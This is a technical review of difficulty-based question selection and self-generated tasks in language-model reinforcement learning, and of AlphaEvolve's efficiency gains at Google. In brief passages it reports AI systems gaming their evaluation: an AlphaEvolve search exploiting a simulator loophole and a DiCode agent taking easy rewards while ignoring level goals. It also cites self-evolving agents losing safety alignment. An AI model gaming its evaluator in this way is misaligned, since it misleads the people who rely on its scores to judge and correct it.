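In *LILO*, Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025) applied the idea of learnability from environment design to language models. They treat each question as one environment among many, like a single maze. Their early work took inspiration from a 2024 method by Rutherford and colleagues, which trains simulated robots on a mixture of random and highly learnable environments. According to *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026), Rutherford's group also found that common estimates of regret, like those used in prioritised level replay, correlate poorly with learnability.

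The theorem in *LILO* concerns one small training step on one question. Let J be the model's expected reward on the question and ∇J its gradient, the direction in which changing the weights raises J fastest. A small step with learning rate β improves J by about β‖∇J‖². If the advantage is the reward minus the average reward, the theorem gives

‖∇J‖² ≤ S · p(1 − p),

where S is the average squared size of the gradient of an answer's log-probability. The proof assumes that the reward arrives only at the end of the answer, and that the products of gradient terms are uncorrelated with the products of advantages that multiply them.

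This is an upper limit on improvement, so a question with low learnability can't help much, while one with high learnability might help a lot or hardly at all. Foster and colleagues conclude that prioritising learnability maximises expected improvement, but that doesn't follow from an upper limit. Their measurements do support a weaker version of the claim. With PPO, an older algorithm that uses a second network to estimate expected reward, learnability had a correlation of 0.71 with the squared gradient on competition mathematics and 0.38 on grade-school problems.

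The theorem also fits standard GRPO less well than some other algorithms, because GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The average squared advantage is then 1 in any group with both right and wrong answers, so p(1 − p) drops out of the bound. A question at p = 0.5 is still preferable to one at p = 0.9, but only because fewer of its groups have all their answers right or all wrong, and a simple filter can remove those groups. Removing the division restores learnability, p(1 − p), to the bound, and Foster and colleagues point out that several attempts to replicate DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, worked better that way.

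### How LILO selects questions, and what it gained

LILO repeats its selection at every training step:

1. Draw a pool of questions at random, usually four times as many as the training batch needs.
2. Have the current model attempt each one eight times.
3. Estimate p from the share of right answers, and compute p(1 − p).
4. Train on the quarter of the pool with the highest learnability.

In the PPO experiments, LILO generated 2,048 attempts per step and discarded three quarters of them, leaving a batch of 512 (eight attempts at each of 64 questions). Unlike Rutherford's method, LILO keeps no archive of learnable tasks for later steps, because Foster and colleagues found that reusing one made language models overfit badly.

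The LILO experiments used three algorithms on models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. One of the algorithms, VinePPO, is a version of PPO that judges how well a partial answer is going by sampling many continuations of it. The MATH dataset contains competition problems, GSM8K contains grade-school problems, and ORZ57K is a mixture of 57,000 questions.

| Algorithm | Training questions | Test accuracy without LILO | Test accuracy with LILO | Reduction in steps to match the baseline's best |
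|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | MATH | 19.1% | 21.8% | 2.5-fold |
| PPO | GSM8K | 51.1% | 53.2% | 1.9-fold |
| VinePPO | MATH | 22.8% | 24.9% | 3.2-fold |
| VinePPO | GSM8K | 53.2% | 55.9% | 3.3-fold |
| GRPO | ORZ57K | 35.5% | 37.1% | 1.5-fold |

The improvement is modest but consistent, and it carried over to questions from other sources. VinePPO trained on MATH scored 28.8% on a college mathematics test with LILO and 26.9% without it.

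Step counts overstate LILO's benefit because each step involves more sampling. A PPO step took 220 seconds without LILO and 280 with it, so needing 2.5 times fewer steps on MATH made training about twice as fast. PPO with LILO needed about 1.6 times as many attempts as plain PPO to reach the same accuracy, and by the same calculation, GRPO with LILO needed about 2.7 times as many as plain GRPO. VinePPO already samples so heavily that LILO lengthened its steps by only 2.5%, so training time on MATH fell by nearly as much as the number of steps.

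These timings may not hold for larger reasoning models. Generating answers took only 20 of the 220 seconds in a plain PPO step, but reasoning models write much longer answers, so fourfold sampling would probably add more to their training time. Foster and colleagues also describe a selection method that uses no more attempts than ordinary training. It starts with two attempts per question, then uses the remaining attempts on questions where learnability looks high. The batches it found were nearly as learnable as LILO's.

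A baseline with an equal budget would also have had the extra attempts, for instance as larger groups or larger batches. Foster and colleagues reply that more samples would not have closed the gap, because the baselines often levelled off at a lower accuracy. They add that training on every sample takes longer than discarding most of them. The point about training time is sound, but the first is less certain, because a baseline with 32 attempts per question might have levelled off at a different accuracy.

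The result most relevant to frontier models is disappointing. Foster and colleagues took Oat-Zero-1.5B, a model that had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning, and continued training it on questions that still had high learnability. Many such questions remained, but accuracy hardly rose. The model may have lacked the capacity to learn more, or may have forgotten old questions as it learned new ones. LILO's gains are evidence of the third grade, shown only on small models, and this experiment suggests the gains will be smaller for models whose training is further along.

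### Difficulty filters in larger models

Larger developers were already using simpler rules to select questions by difficulty in early 2025. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, discards every question that the model answers correctly in all 16 attempts or in none, and keeps sampling until the batch is full.

The DAPO team trained a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics, adding five changes to GRPO one after another. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong school students, rose from 30% to 42% with the first four changes and to 50% with the fifth, the filter. The filter's 8-point gain was the largest of the five, though the gains might have differed if the changes had been added in another order. With the filter, training also reached a given accuracy sooner, despite the extra sampling. The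 team explains that the longest answers usually determine how long generation takes, so additional answers add relatively little time.

*Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a different rule, used for a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The team estimated each question's difficulty from ten attempts, ordered training from easy to hard, and sampled questions in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the model's success rate. This rule gives the greatest weight to questions the model never solves, although their learnability is zero.

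Meta selected training data by difficulty at several stages of training Llama 4, according to its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025). Before reinforcement learning on its Maverick model, it removed more than half of the example answers as too easy. It then alternated between training Maverick and using it to pick out medium-to-hard questions. For the much larger Behemoth, which was still in training at the time of the announcement, Meta raised the difficulty over time and dropped questions with zero advantage. Meta said that dropping these questions and mixing several skills in each batch were instrumental in improving mathematics, reasoning and coding. It gave no separate figure for the effect of dropping questions, and its reported tenfold gain in training efficiency refers to new infrastructure.

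Difficulty selection has the top grade of evidence because companies used it to train Kimi k1.5 and Llama 4, which were near the frontier in early 2025. Researchers still used it as a baseline in August 2026, when *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) proposed adding extra weight for rare correct answers on hard questions.

The rule's main weakness is that it discards hard questions that the model can occasionally solve. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) attributes this to the fixed number of attempts per question. At p = 0.05, eight attempts all fail 66% of the time, while 32 attempts all fail 19% of the time. *Reinforce-Ada* therefore makes more attempts at hard questions. *CurES* (ICLR 2026) likewise treats the choice of questions and the number of attempts at each as separate decisions.

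### Borrowed from environment design or found independently?

Neither *DAPO* nor *Kimi k1.5* cites any work on environment design or curriculum learning, and Meta's announcement credits no earlier work for its filter. Missing citations are weak evidence of independent discovery, since researchers often absorb ideas without remembering the source, but other details also suggest it.

*DAPO* justifies its filter by the zero advantages that GRPO's formula produces. Anyone watching training closely would notice a growing share of questions that the model always answers correctly, and dropping them is an obvious response. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later revisions, describes the same filter in PRIME, a training method from February 2025. *DAPO* cites PRIME, but only as one of several projects that had difficulty reproducing DeepSeek's results.

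Kimi's rule gives the greatest weight to questions with no learnability, so it is unlikely to have come from Rutherford's work. It can't have come from LILO either, because the Kimi k1.5 report first appeared in January 2025, a month before the LILO paper, although Foster and colleagues list it among later papers that support their findings. Teaching in order of difficulty was already an established idea in machine learning by 2009, long before either paper.

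Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026) reach the same idea through theory rather than environment design. In *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I*, they prove that a model can use less compute if its own performance determines which questions it trains on. Their method builds on boosting, a technique from the 1990s in which each new model is trained mainly on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. Let d be a measure of the complexity of the class of models, ε the target error rate, and C a measure of how poorly the starting model covers the correct reasoning. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of attempts falls from dC/ε to dC + d/ε. With C = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, it falls from 100,000d to 1,100d. The proof assumes that some model in the class answers every question correctly, so a ninetyfold reduction is unlikely in practice.

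The evidence favors the view that the filters used with large models were discovered independently of environment design. Environment design did lead to LILO, but LILO's main experiments compare it with uniform sampling, not with a filter like DAPO's. It is therefore unknown how much ranking questions by learnability adds to simply dropping the useless ones, though in AdA a simple filter accounted for much of the benefit.

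Even a generous estimate of the value of filtering leaves little to credit to research on environment design. Suppose reinforcement learning took a fifth of a training run's compute and filtering halved that part. The run would need 10% less compute, a gain x of about 0.11. At g = 10 this equals 17 days of ordinary progress, or between 10 and 55 days across the whole interval for g. The fifth and the halving are both invented, because developers have not published the real figures. The labs would probably have filtered their questions anyway, in which case most of those days would have been saved without any research on environment design.

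### Models that write their own questions

Filtering can only choose among existing questions. A model that writes new ones as it improves would be closer to open-ended learning, and might keep going after human-written questions run out. *Absolute Zero* (2025) introduced a training loop of this kind, in which one language model plays two roles:

1. As proposer, the model writes a task.
2. An environment checks that the task is valid and supplies the correct answer.
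3. As solver, the model attempts the task.
4. Training rewards the solver for correct answers, and the proposer for tasks that should improve the solver.

The proposer's "learnability reward" represents the improvement expected from training on a task, but it is not defined as p(1 − p). The implemented version uses programming tasks, so running the code in Python determines the correct answer. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes the three types of task as deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning. That follow-up study covered only models with 3 and 7 billion parameters because computing power was limited.

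R-Zero (Huang et al., 2025) extended the idea to questions that no program can check. A challenger writes questions, and a solver answers each one several times. R-Zero treats the solver's most common answer as correct. According to *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026), the challenger earns reward when the solver is uncertain and loses some for repetitive wording. R-Zero then keeps the questions on which 30% to 80% of the solver's answers agree.

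This filter has a serious flaw. It lets through badly posed questions, because people and models disagree about those as well as about hard ones. Suppose the challenger asks when a train will arrive but leaves out its speed. If perhaps 40% of the solver's guesses agree, the question passes as moderately difficult. The filter rejects a sound question that the solver nearly always gets right. Foster and colleagues had noted the same limitation in learnability. Asking a model to guess a coin flip gives p = 0.5 and the highest possible score, even though there is nothing to learn.

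*Questioning the Questions* (2026) sampled 200 questions from each of five rounds of R-Zero and had GPT-5.6-Sol judge whether they were valid. The valid share fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. The paper also compared training a 4-billion-parameter model on the original questions with training it on repaired versions. The two runs looked similar early on, but the model trained on repaired questions finished with an average of 49.91 across seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.54 for the other. Invalid questions therefore explain part of R-Zero's decline, though the experiment does not show that they explain all of it.

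### Whether the gains last

Training on self-generated tasks tends to produce its gains early. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), models of 3 and 7 billion parameters learned to answer questions using a search engine, practising only on tasks that a proposer model wrote. Performance peaked within about 50 training steps for both models. Results after the second round depended on the model's size, and later rounds added little or nothing.

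*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) proposes that once a model has extracted the learnable information from its own tasks, further training mostly teaches it to imitate itself. The paper also cites research in which an isolated society of self-evolving agents gradually lost its safety alignment. If that happens in larger systems, long self-training would make them less safe as well as bring diminishing returns.

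Outside material seems to help. *RemoteZero* (2026) trained a model for geospatial reasoning without human-labelled answers. On a fixed set of queries, accuracy improved over six rounds and then started to level off. It kept improving when the researchers doubled the accumulated queries at each version. This shows that a plateau need not be permanent, but the new queries came from an existing dataset, so the experiment is poor evidence that a closed loop can keep improving without outside material. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) gives R-Zero's challenger a few human-written examples and trains the solver on medium-difficulty tasks from human and synthetic sources.

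Another way to keep the questions valid is to have the model adjust a reliable task generator. In *From Trainee to Trainer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used a puzzle in which several agents must cross a grid without colliding or falling into holes. After each round of training, a 4-billion-parameter model reviewed its failures and chose the map sizes, the number of holes and the frequency of conflicts for the next round. An ordinary algorithm then built the puzzles, so each one had a known solution.

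On puzzles with three agents, the untrained model produced valid plans 14.8% of the time. Training on randomly chosen settings raised this to 40.4%, while training instead on settings the model chose itself raised it to 51.7%. Letting the model choose therefore accounts for about 11 of the 37 points gained, and ordinary reinforcement learning for the rest. With five agents, the advantage over random settings shrank to 3.6 points. The experiment covers only one kind of puzzle.

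DiCode, a system by Mitsides and colleagues, connects self-written tasks to environment design. A language model writes code for new levels of the survival game Craftax, and a separate agent trains on them. The system archives past levels and uses learnability to choose which ones the language model modifies next. The agent's average return was 17% higher than with the strongest alternative method, and it won some late-game fights that agents trained with earlier methods always lost.

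Success rates in DiCode could also be misleading. The agent could earn easy rewards by gathering resources and ignoring a level's goal, which made a manageable level look impossibly hard. Mitsides and colleagues added a large bonus for completing the goal, so that failing a level would indicate that it was hard.

None of these projects reports using self-written tasks to train a frontier model. The language-model experiments mostly use models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and DiCode trains a game agent, so the gains remain in the third grade of evidence. Frontier developers may use similar loops privately, and these would work best in domains where answers can be checked, such as programming. The published evidence is much stronger for choosing questions by difficulty than for having models invent them.

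## AlphaEvolve and the efficiency of Google's AI systems

Open-ended methods can also improve the code and hardware that run frontier AI systems. The clearest documented case is AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary code search. *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the company's May announcement, listed discoveries that were already in use in Google's data centres and in the training of Gemini.

### The search loop

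A person sets up each problem by supplying a seed program, an evaluator and, if useful, background such as research papers. The seed has to run, but it can be crude. Markers in its code show which parts the system may rewrite. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues explain in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), a technical white paper, the system then repeats six steps:

1. Draw a parent program from the archive, along with a few others as inspiration.
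2. Build a prompt from these programs, their scores and the background material. Some of the wording varies at random, which encourages different ideas.
3. Ask a Gemini model for an edit. The model returns pieces of the old code, each paired with a replacement, or a complete rewrite if the program is short.
4. Apply the edit to the parent to make a child program.
5. Run the evaluator on the child to get one or more scores.
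6. Store the child and its scores in the archive.

AlphaEvolve uses its archive to select parent programs in the first step. The archive's design draws on MAP-Elites and on island models, in which several populations evolve side by side, so the search can keep improving its best programs without losing variety.

The 2025 version of AlphaEvolve used two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many candidates quickly and Gemini 2.0 Pro for fewer but better suggestions. It ran new programs on easy tests first and ran only the promising ones on harder tests. This saved a lot of computing, since a full evaluation could take around 100 hours of processor time and a search might need thousands of candidates. AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch (2023), evolved one short Python function at a time and needed millions of samples from its language model.

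### A faster kernel for training Gemini

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on an AI chip. Training a language model largely involves multiplying big matrices, and the kernel for this splits each multiplication into smaller blocks, or tiles. The right tile size balances calculation against moving data around the chip, and it depends on the shapes of the matrices and on hardware details. Google's engineers therefore either ran a new search for every shape, which interrupted research, or spent months writing a general rule by hand.

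Novikov and colleagues had AlphaEvolve write the rule. The evaluator timed the kernel on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, using matrix shapes collected from the kernel's users. Half of the shapes guided the search, and the other half tested whether the rule also worked on shapes the search hadn't used. The kernel ran 23% faster on average with the evolved rule than with the experts' rule, which cut Gemini's overall training time by 1%. Google put the evolved rule into production, so this result has the top grade of evidence.

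Together, the two figures imply that the kernel had taken up only about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version could have saved no more than that. Larger savings have to come from improving many parts of the training system.

### Recovered capacity in data centres

Google's scheduler, Borg, assigns computing jobs to machines. If a machine runs out of memory while some of its processors are idle, it can't accept another job, and the idle processors are stranded. AlphaEvolve evolved a scoring rule that helps Borg choose among the machines able to run a job. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The rule is

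score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and Borg favours the machine with the highest score. The last two terms are smallest when c and m are equal, so the rule prefers machines on which the job uses up processors and memory at the same rate.

Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. The first machine has 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free, so c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. The second has 4 processors and 80 gigabytes free, so c is 0.5, m is 0.1 and the score is −5.8. The first machine has the higher score, so the job goes there. Placing it on the second would leave 72 gigabytes of memory but only 2 processors free.

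Novikov and colleagues evolved the rule in a simulator built from past records of Google's data centres, then tested it on more recent workloads. After introducing it everywhere, Google confirmed by measurement that it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. This is the best-supported of AlphaEvolve's gains, because it was measured in live operation as well as in simulation. Its benefit to AI is less clear, because the rule deals with processors and memory across all of Google's workloads, and Google hasn't published how much of the recovered capacity goes to training or running Gemini.

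### Attention code and chip circuits

AlphaEvolve also worked on FlashAttention, a fast implementation of attention, the operation a transformer uses to relate the words of a text to one another. It edited low-level code that a compiler had generated and already optimised, which engineers rarely edit. For one heavily used model running on GPUs, it made the attention kernel 32% faster and the code that prepares the kernel's inputs and handles its outputs 15% faster. These speedups apply only to those parts of the model, and to running it rather than training it. Novikov and colleagues report deploying the tiling and scheduling rules, but do not mention deploying the attention code.

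The chip result probably made the least difference, though it sounds the most impressive. AlphaEvolve rewrote the description of an arithmetic circuit used for matrix multiplication in TPUs, removing unnecessary bits. Google's designers checked the change and included it in an upcoming chip. But Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that the software that turns such descriptions into physical layouts had independently found the same improvement, so the chip would probably have had it anyway.

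Google's later descriptions leave out this qualification. In *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, which announced a preview for paying customers, Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) wrote that AlphaEvolve had accelerated the design of next-generation TPUs by discovering more efficient arithmetic circuits. All the performance figures come from Google, which now sells the system, and the white paper is a more careful source than the publicity.

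### What Google disclosed in 2026

In May 2026, a year after the first announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a core part of the company's infrastructure and a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, said a counterintuitive circuit that AlphaEvolve had proposed was now in the silicon. Google DeepMind didn't give a measurement of the circuit's benefit or say whether it was the same change as in 2025. AlphaEvolve also reduced the extra writing to storage in Spanner, Google's database, by 20%. Google DeepMind gave no new figure for Gemini's training time.

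Google DeepMind also reported that AlphaEvolve had found better cache replacement policies in two days, a task that had previously taken people months. A cache is a small, fast memory close to the processor, and its replacement policy decides what to discard when it is full. The claim matches an experiment in *ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026), which used AlphaEvolve to rewrite the policy in a chip simulator, starting from Mockingjay, the best published policy. On recorded workloads from Google's servers, two days of search produced a policy that let the simulated processor complete 5.3% more instructions per clock cycle than it did with the previous best.

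The two-day search was among Gupta and colleagues' more favourable results. On SPEC 2006, a set of test programs that chip researchers have studied for years, the search took 18 days and gained 0.9%. They estimate that AlphaEvolve made its gains three to five times as fast as people had made earlier ones. Part of the larger gain on Google's workloads may have come from tailoring the policy to them. *Agentic Architect* (2026), a similar project, also evolved a policy from Mockingjay and improved on it by about 0.5%, but both policies did much worse on Google workloads that the search had not used. A tailored policy could still be valuable to Google, which runs those workloads all day, but the published gains come from a simulator, not a finished chip.

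According to the May account, insights from AlphaEvolve reduced the storage footprint of software by nearly 9%. This figure appears to come from *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026), which covers work on inlining. A compiler inlines a function when it replaces a call to the function with the function's own code. An inlining rule written by AlphaEvolve made more than ten of Google's programs 8.79% smaller on average than the compiler's hand-written rule did. But Google was already using a neural network to decide which calls to inline, and that made the programs 8.52% smaller than the hand-written rule, so AlphaEvolve's rule improved on the existing system by only about 0.3%. Its more practical advantage is that it is 143 lines of ordinary code, with no neural network to retrain.

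Chen and colleagues also tried to evolve an inlining rule that made programs run faster. When they started from a rule that never inlined anything, about a week of search with Gemini 3 Pro failed to beat the human-written rule. The search beat it only when they started from the best rule an earlier search had found. AlphaEvolve may therefore depend on having good code to start from, at least on problems where each evaluation is slow and noisy.

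### How many days of progress the 1% saving is worth

The saving in Gemini's training time is the one disclosed gain that applies to a whole training run, so it can be converted into days of ordinary progress. Cutting the time by 1% means that the same hardware does 1/0.99 times as much work, a gain x of about 0.0101. If efficiency grows threefold a year,

t = 365 · ln(1/0.99) / ln(3) ≈ 3.3 days.

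Until recently, a common estimate was that algorithmic efficiency improved threefold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) derived this figure from the falling cost of running open models on benchmarks, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, so it applies to running models and not to training them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two similar figures. One is an older Epoch AI estimate that the training compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. The other is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the gain is fourfold a year.

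Anson Ho, in an Epoch AI newsletter, considers threefold a year too conservative. With his own best guess of tenfold a year, the saving is worth 1.6 days. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, gives a still higher figure. It tracks the least training compute any model has used to reach a given level, so it mainly measures how quickly later models catch up with earlier ones.

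| Yearly growth in efficiency | Basis | Value of a 1% cut in training time |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of Ho's 80% interval | 5.3 days |
| 3-fold | *The Price of Progress* | 3.3 days |
| 10-fold | Ho's best guess | 1.6 days |
| 50-fold | High end of Ho's interval | 0.9 days |
| 60-fold | MIRI | 0.9 days |

The conversion treats two kinds of improvement as equivalent. Estimates of efficiency growth usually count the arithmetic needed to reach a given capability, while a faster kernel does the same arithmetic in less time. An hour saved on a chip is equally useful either way, but one kind of improvement may have more room to grow than the other. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach examined a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Between 2024 and 2026, improvements that left the amount of arithmetic unchanged made training only about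 1.1 times as fast, and reductions in arithmetic accounted for nearly all the rest of the speedup. The contest began with highly optimised code, as Gemini's training presumably did, so a 1% gain from one tiling rule is respectable for an improvement that leaves the arithmetic unchanged.

If a training run received its full share of the capacity recovered in data centres, it would have 0.7% more compute, equivalent to another 1.1 days of growth at a tenfold annual rate, but it may have received much less.

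### What the conversion leaves out

Google may have made other gains it hasn't published. It has been using AlphaEvolve for well over a year since the 1% figure appeared, and Gemini's training involves many kernels besides the one AlphaEvolve improved. At tenfold growth, it would take about 19 cuts of 1% to equal a month of progress. Google may have made that many, but there is no evidence that it has. It has a commercial reason to advertise large savings, but also a reason not to tell competitors how efficiently it trains its models.

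Repeated gains would compound. If AlphaEvolve found a new 1% cut every month, Gemini's training time would fall by 11% over a year, equivalent to about 19 days of tenfold annual growth. It would fall by another 11% the next year if AlphaEvolve kept finding such cuts. Faster training could also mean that a better Gemini is available sooner to generate edits for AlphaEvolve. This feedback is weak at present, since a 1% cut ends a three-month training run only about one day earlier. In 2025, Novikov and colleagues described the gains as moderate and said each round of feedback took months.

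AlphaEvolve also saved engineers' time. According to the white paper, the search cut the work of optimising the kernel from several months to days, although the announcement gives the original time as "weeks". This also affects how much of the faster kernel's value to credit to AlphaEvolve. If Google's engineers would have written an equally good rule three months later, AlphaEvolve's counterfactual contribution is a 1% saving for those three months, plus whatever the engineers achieved with the time they gained. If they would never have found such a rule, the whole saving counts for as long as Google uses the kernel. The conversion therefore probably overstates the value of the new rule and omits the value of the labour saved, which could be larger.

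The computing used by the search has to be subtracted from the savings. Google hasn't published how much the kernel search used. It was probably small compared with training Gemini, but a 1% saving leaves less room for overheads than a 23% saving would.

### Efficiency without new abilities

None of the deployed gains directly makes Gemini more capable. A faster kernel computes the same matrix products, so a model trained with it learns the same things a little sooner. The saved compute improves capability only if Google uses it, for example for more training, and 1% more training adds at most the equivalent of a few days of ordinary progress.

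AlphaEvolve needs an automatic evaluator, which helps explain why its disclosed contributions are to efficiency. A computer can time a kernel in moments, but finding out whether a new training method makes a frontier model more capable requires training one, which takes vastly more than 100 hours of processor time. AlphaEvolve can test such methods on small models, as it does with an image classifier in one of the white paper's examples. But many improvements found at small scale help less than expected at large scale, and small-scale tests don't identify which ones.

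A bad candidate for either of the rules that Google deployed could waste resources but couldn't produce a wrong answer. The scheduling rule only ranks machines that can already run the job, and the tiling rule only changes how the kernel divides up a multiplication. AlphaEvolve could have broken the calculation in the attention code, so the system compared each candidate with the original on random inputs, and human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs.

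Evaluators are harder to build when speed isn't the only requirement. In the cache experiments, the language models sometimes proposed policies that exceeded the memory limit or would be impractical in hardware. The search also exploited a loophole in the simulator, which existed because the simulator's designers had assumed that users would act in good faith. Gupta and colleagues added a penalty for long programs and checked the final designs by hand. People still have to define the problem and verify that a high score represents a real improvement.

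AlphaEvolve might eventually contribute to capability more directly. Novikov and colleagues suggest training future Gemini models on what it achieves with the current ones, a form of distillation. AlphaEvolve has also found new mathematical constructions by giving Gemini thousands of attempts and an evaluator, but this does not show that the search has improved Gemini itself. In 2026 Google DeepMind said AlphaEvolve was advancing neural network building blocks, among other areas, but did not report a result for any Gemini model.

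### Similar systems elsewhere

*KernelEvolve* (2025) describes Meta's own system, which runs continuously in the company's production infrastructure and generates kernels for several types of AI chip. The system made kernels 1.25 to 17 times as fast, including kernels for Meta's language models and the recommendation systems behind its advertising. These figures are for individual kernels, so they aren't comparable with the 1% saving on Gemini's whole training run. A kernel that becomes 17 times as fast may also have been poorly optimised to begin with.

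Google made AlphaEvolve available to all of its cloud customers in 2026, and some early users had reported much larger improvements than Google's own. According to Google DeepMind, the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformer models while improving the model's quality. Differences in the quality of the existing code probably explain much of the variation in reported gains. Frontier developers employ specialists to tune their most expensive code, which leaves less room for improvement.

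*K-Search* (2026) compared three systems that generate GPU kernels with FlashInfer, a library optimised by experts. Two were the evolutionary searches OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, and the third was K-Search, a newer system that maintains and updates a model of the search problem. The generated kernels were rarely faster than the experts' versions. On one type of attention kernel, OpenEvolve's best version reached at least half of FlashInfer's speed on 50% of the workloads, ShinkaEvolve's on 39.6%, and K-Search's on 87.5%. AlphaEvolve did beat an expert-designed rule at Google, but on the narrower task of choosing tile sizes for an existing kernel.

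## How much of the gain comes from evolutionary search

AlphaEvolve's results depend on a strong language model, an automatic evaluator, the people who set up the problem, and an evolutionary search that selects the programs for the model's next prompt. Only the search comes from research on open-ended and quality-diversity methods, so the contribution of those methods is the improvement the search makes over independent attempts by the same model.

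Evolutionary search lets the model build on earlier programs, and it uses scores and an archive to choose which ones. A far simpler system can also show a model its earlier programs, so evidence that building on them helps does not by itself show that the archive helps.

### AlphaEvolve's ablations

Novikov and colleagues tested reduced versions of AlphaEvolve on two mathematical tasks. One was finding ways to multiply small matrices with fewer multiplications. The other was the kissing number problem, which is to find how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping.

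| Version | What changed | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No evolution | The model edits the same initial program every time | Both |
| No context | The prompt leaves out background on the problem | Both |
| Small model only | One small language model replaces the mixture of models | Matrices |
| No full-file evolution | The model can rewrite only one function | Matrices |
| No meta-prompt evolution | The model no longer suggests its own instructions | Matrices |

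On average over three runs, every reduced version did worse than the full system with the same compute budget. Novikov and colleagues show the results only as curves and call each component's contribution significant.

The version without evolution loses both the archive and the chance to build on earlier programs. Its poor results show that at least one of these helps, but not which one. The results probably understate what independent attempts could achieve, because every attempt has to edit the same simple starting program. The ablations did not cover the kernel and scheduling rules that Google deployed, so it is unknown how much of those gains depended on evolution.

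### Multiplying 4-by-4 matrices with 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result came from the matrix task. Multiplying two 2-by-2 matrices the ordinary way takes eight multiplications, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. A 4-by-4 matrix is a 2-by-2 arrangement of 2-by-2 blocks, so applying Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. It was the first improvement in 56 years among methods that also extend to larger matrices, apart from a 47-multiplication method that works only in arithmetic modulo 2.

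Each such method corresponds to a table of coefficients, and researchers already had numerical programs that search for good tables. AlphaEvolve evolved one of these programs. The evaluator ran each version from several random starting points and scored it on the fewest multiplications it reached and how often it reached them. It also rounded the coefficients to whole or half numbers to ensure the method was exact.

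The search began with a standard optimiser. In the example Novikov and colleagues give, 15 mutations changed its starting values, added random noise and rewrote the function it minimises. A single attempt is unlikely to make all those changes, so this is a good argument for building on earlier programs. But the model might have written an equally good optimiser from scratch if asked, and for some matrix sizes the researchers got better results by adding their own ideas to the starting program.

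Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, doubts that the result has much practical value. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications, so for matrices of real numbers the method needs between 50 and 144 real multiplications. Applied repeatedly to very large n × n matrices, it takes about n^2.792 steps, compared with n^2.807 for Strassen's method and n^2.37 for the best theoretical method known at the time.

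### A comparison with simple samplers

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested the archive and selection more directly, by comparing evolutionary systems with two simple methods. Independent sampling asks a language model for a complete program many times and keeps the best. Sequential sampling also lets the model build on earlier programs:

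1. Ask the model for 20 programs and run them.
2. For each new program, pick three at random from those that ran successfully, and show the model their code and scores.
3. Collect another 20 programs in this way, and continue for ten generations.
4. Start again from scratch if any budget remains.

Neither method keeps an archive or favours high-scoring parents.

AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so the main comparison was with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system. ShinkaEvolve rejects programs that are too similar to earlier ones and learns which of several language models to call. ShinkaEvolve's lead author, Robert Lange, helped with the runs. The comparison used nine problems from the AlphaEvolve white paper. Each method got $20 of model calls per problem, the same minimal instructions and models from the Gemini 2.5 family. These models could not have memorised AlphaEvolve's answers, because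 their training data ended before Google announced it.

| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
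| Erdős's minimum overlap | Lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance | Lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles | Higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

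Sequential sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, tied on two and lost on three. Independent sampling beat it on two, tied on two and lost on five. Building on earlier programs therefore seems to have helped, but ShinkaEvolve's more elaborate way of choosing which programs to build on gave it no clear advantage. The two simpler methods took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve.

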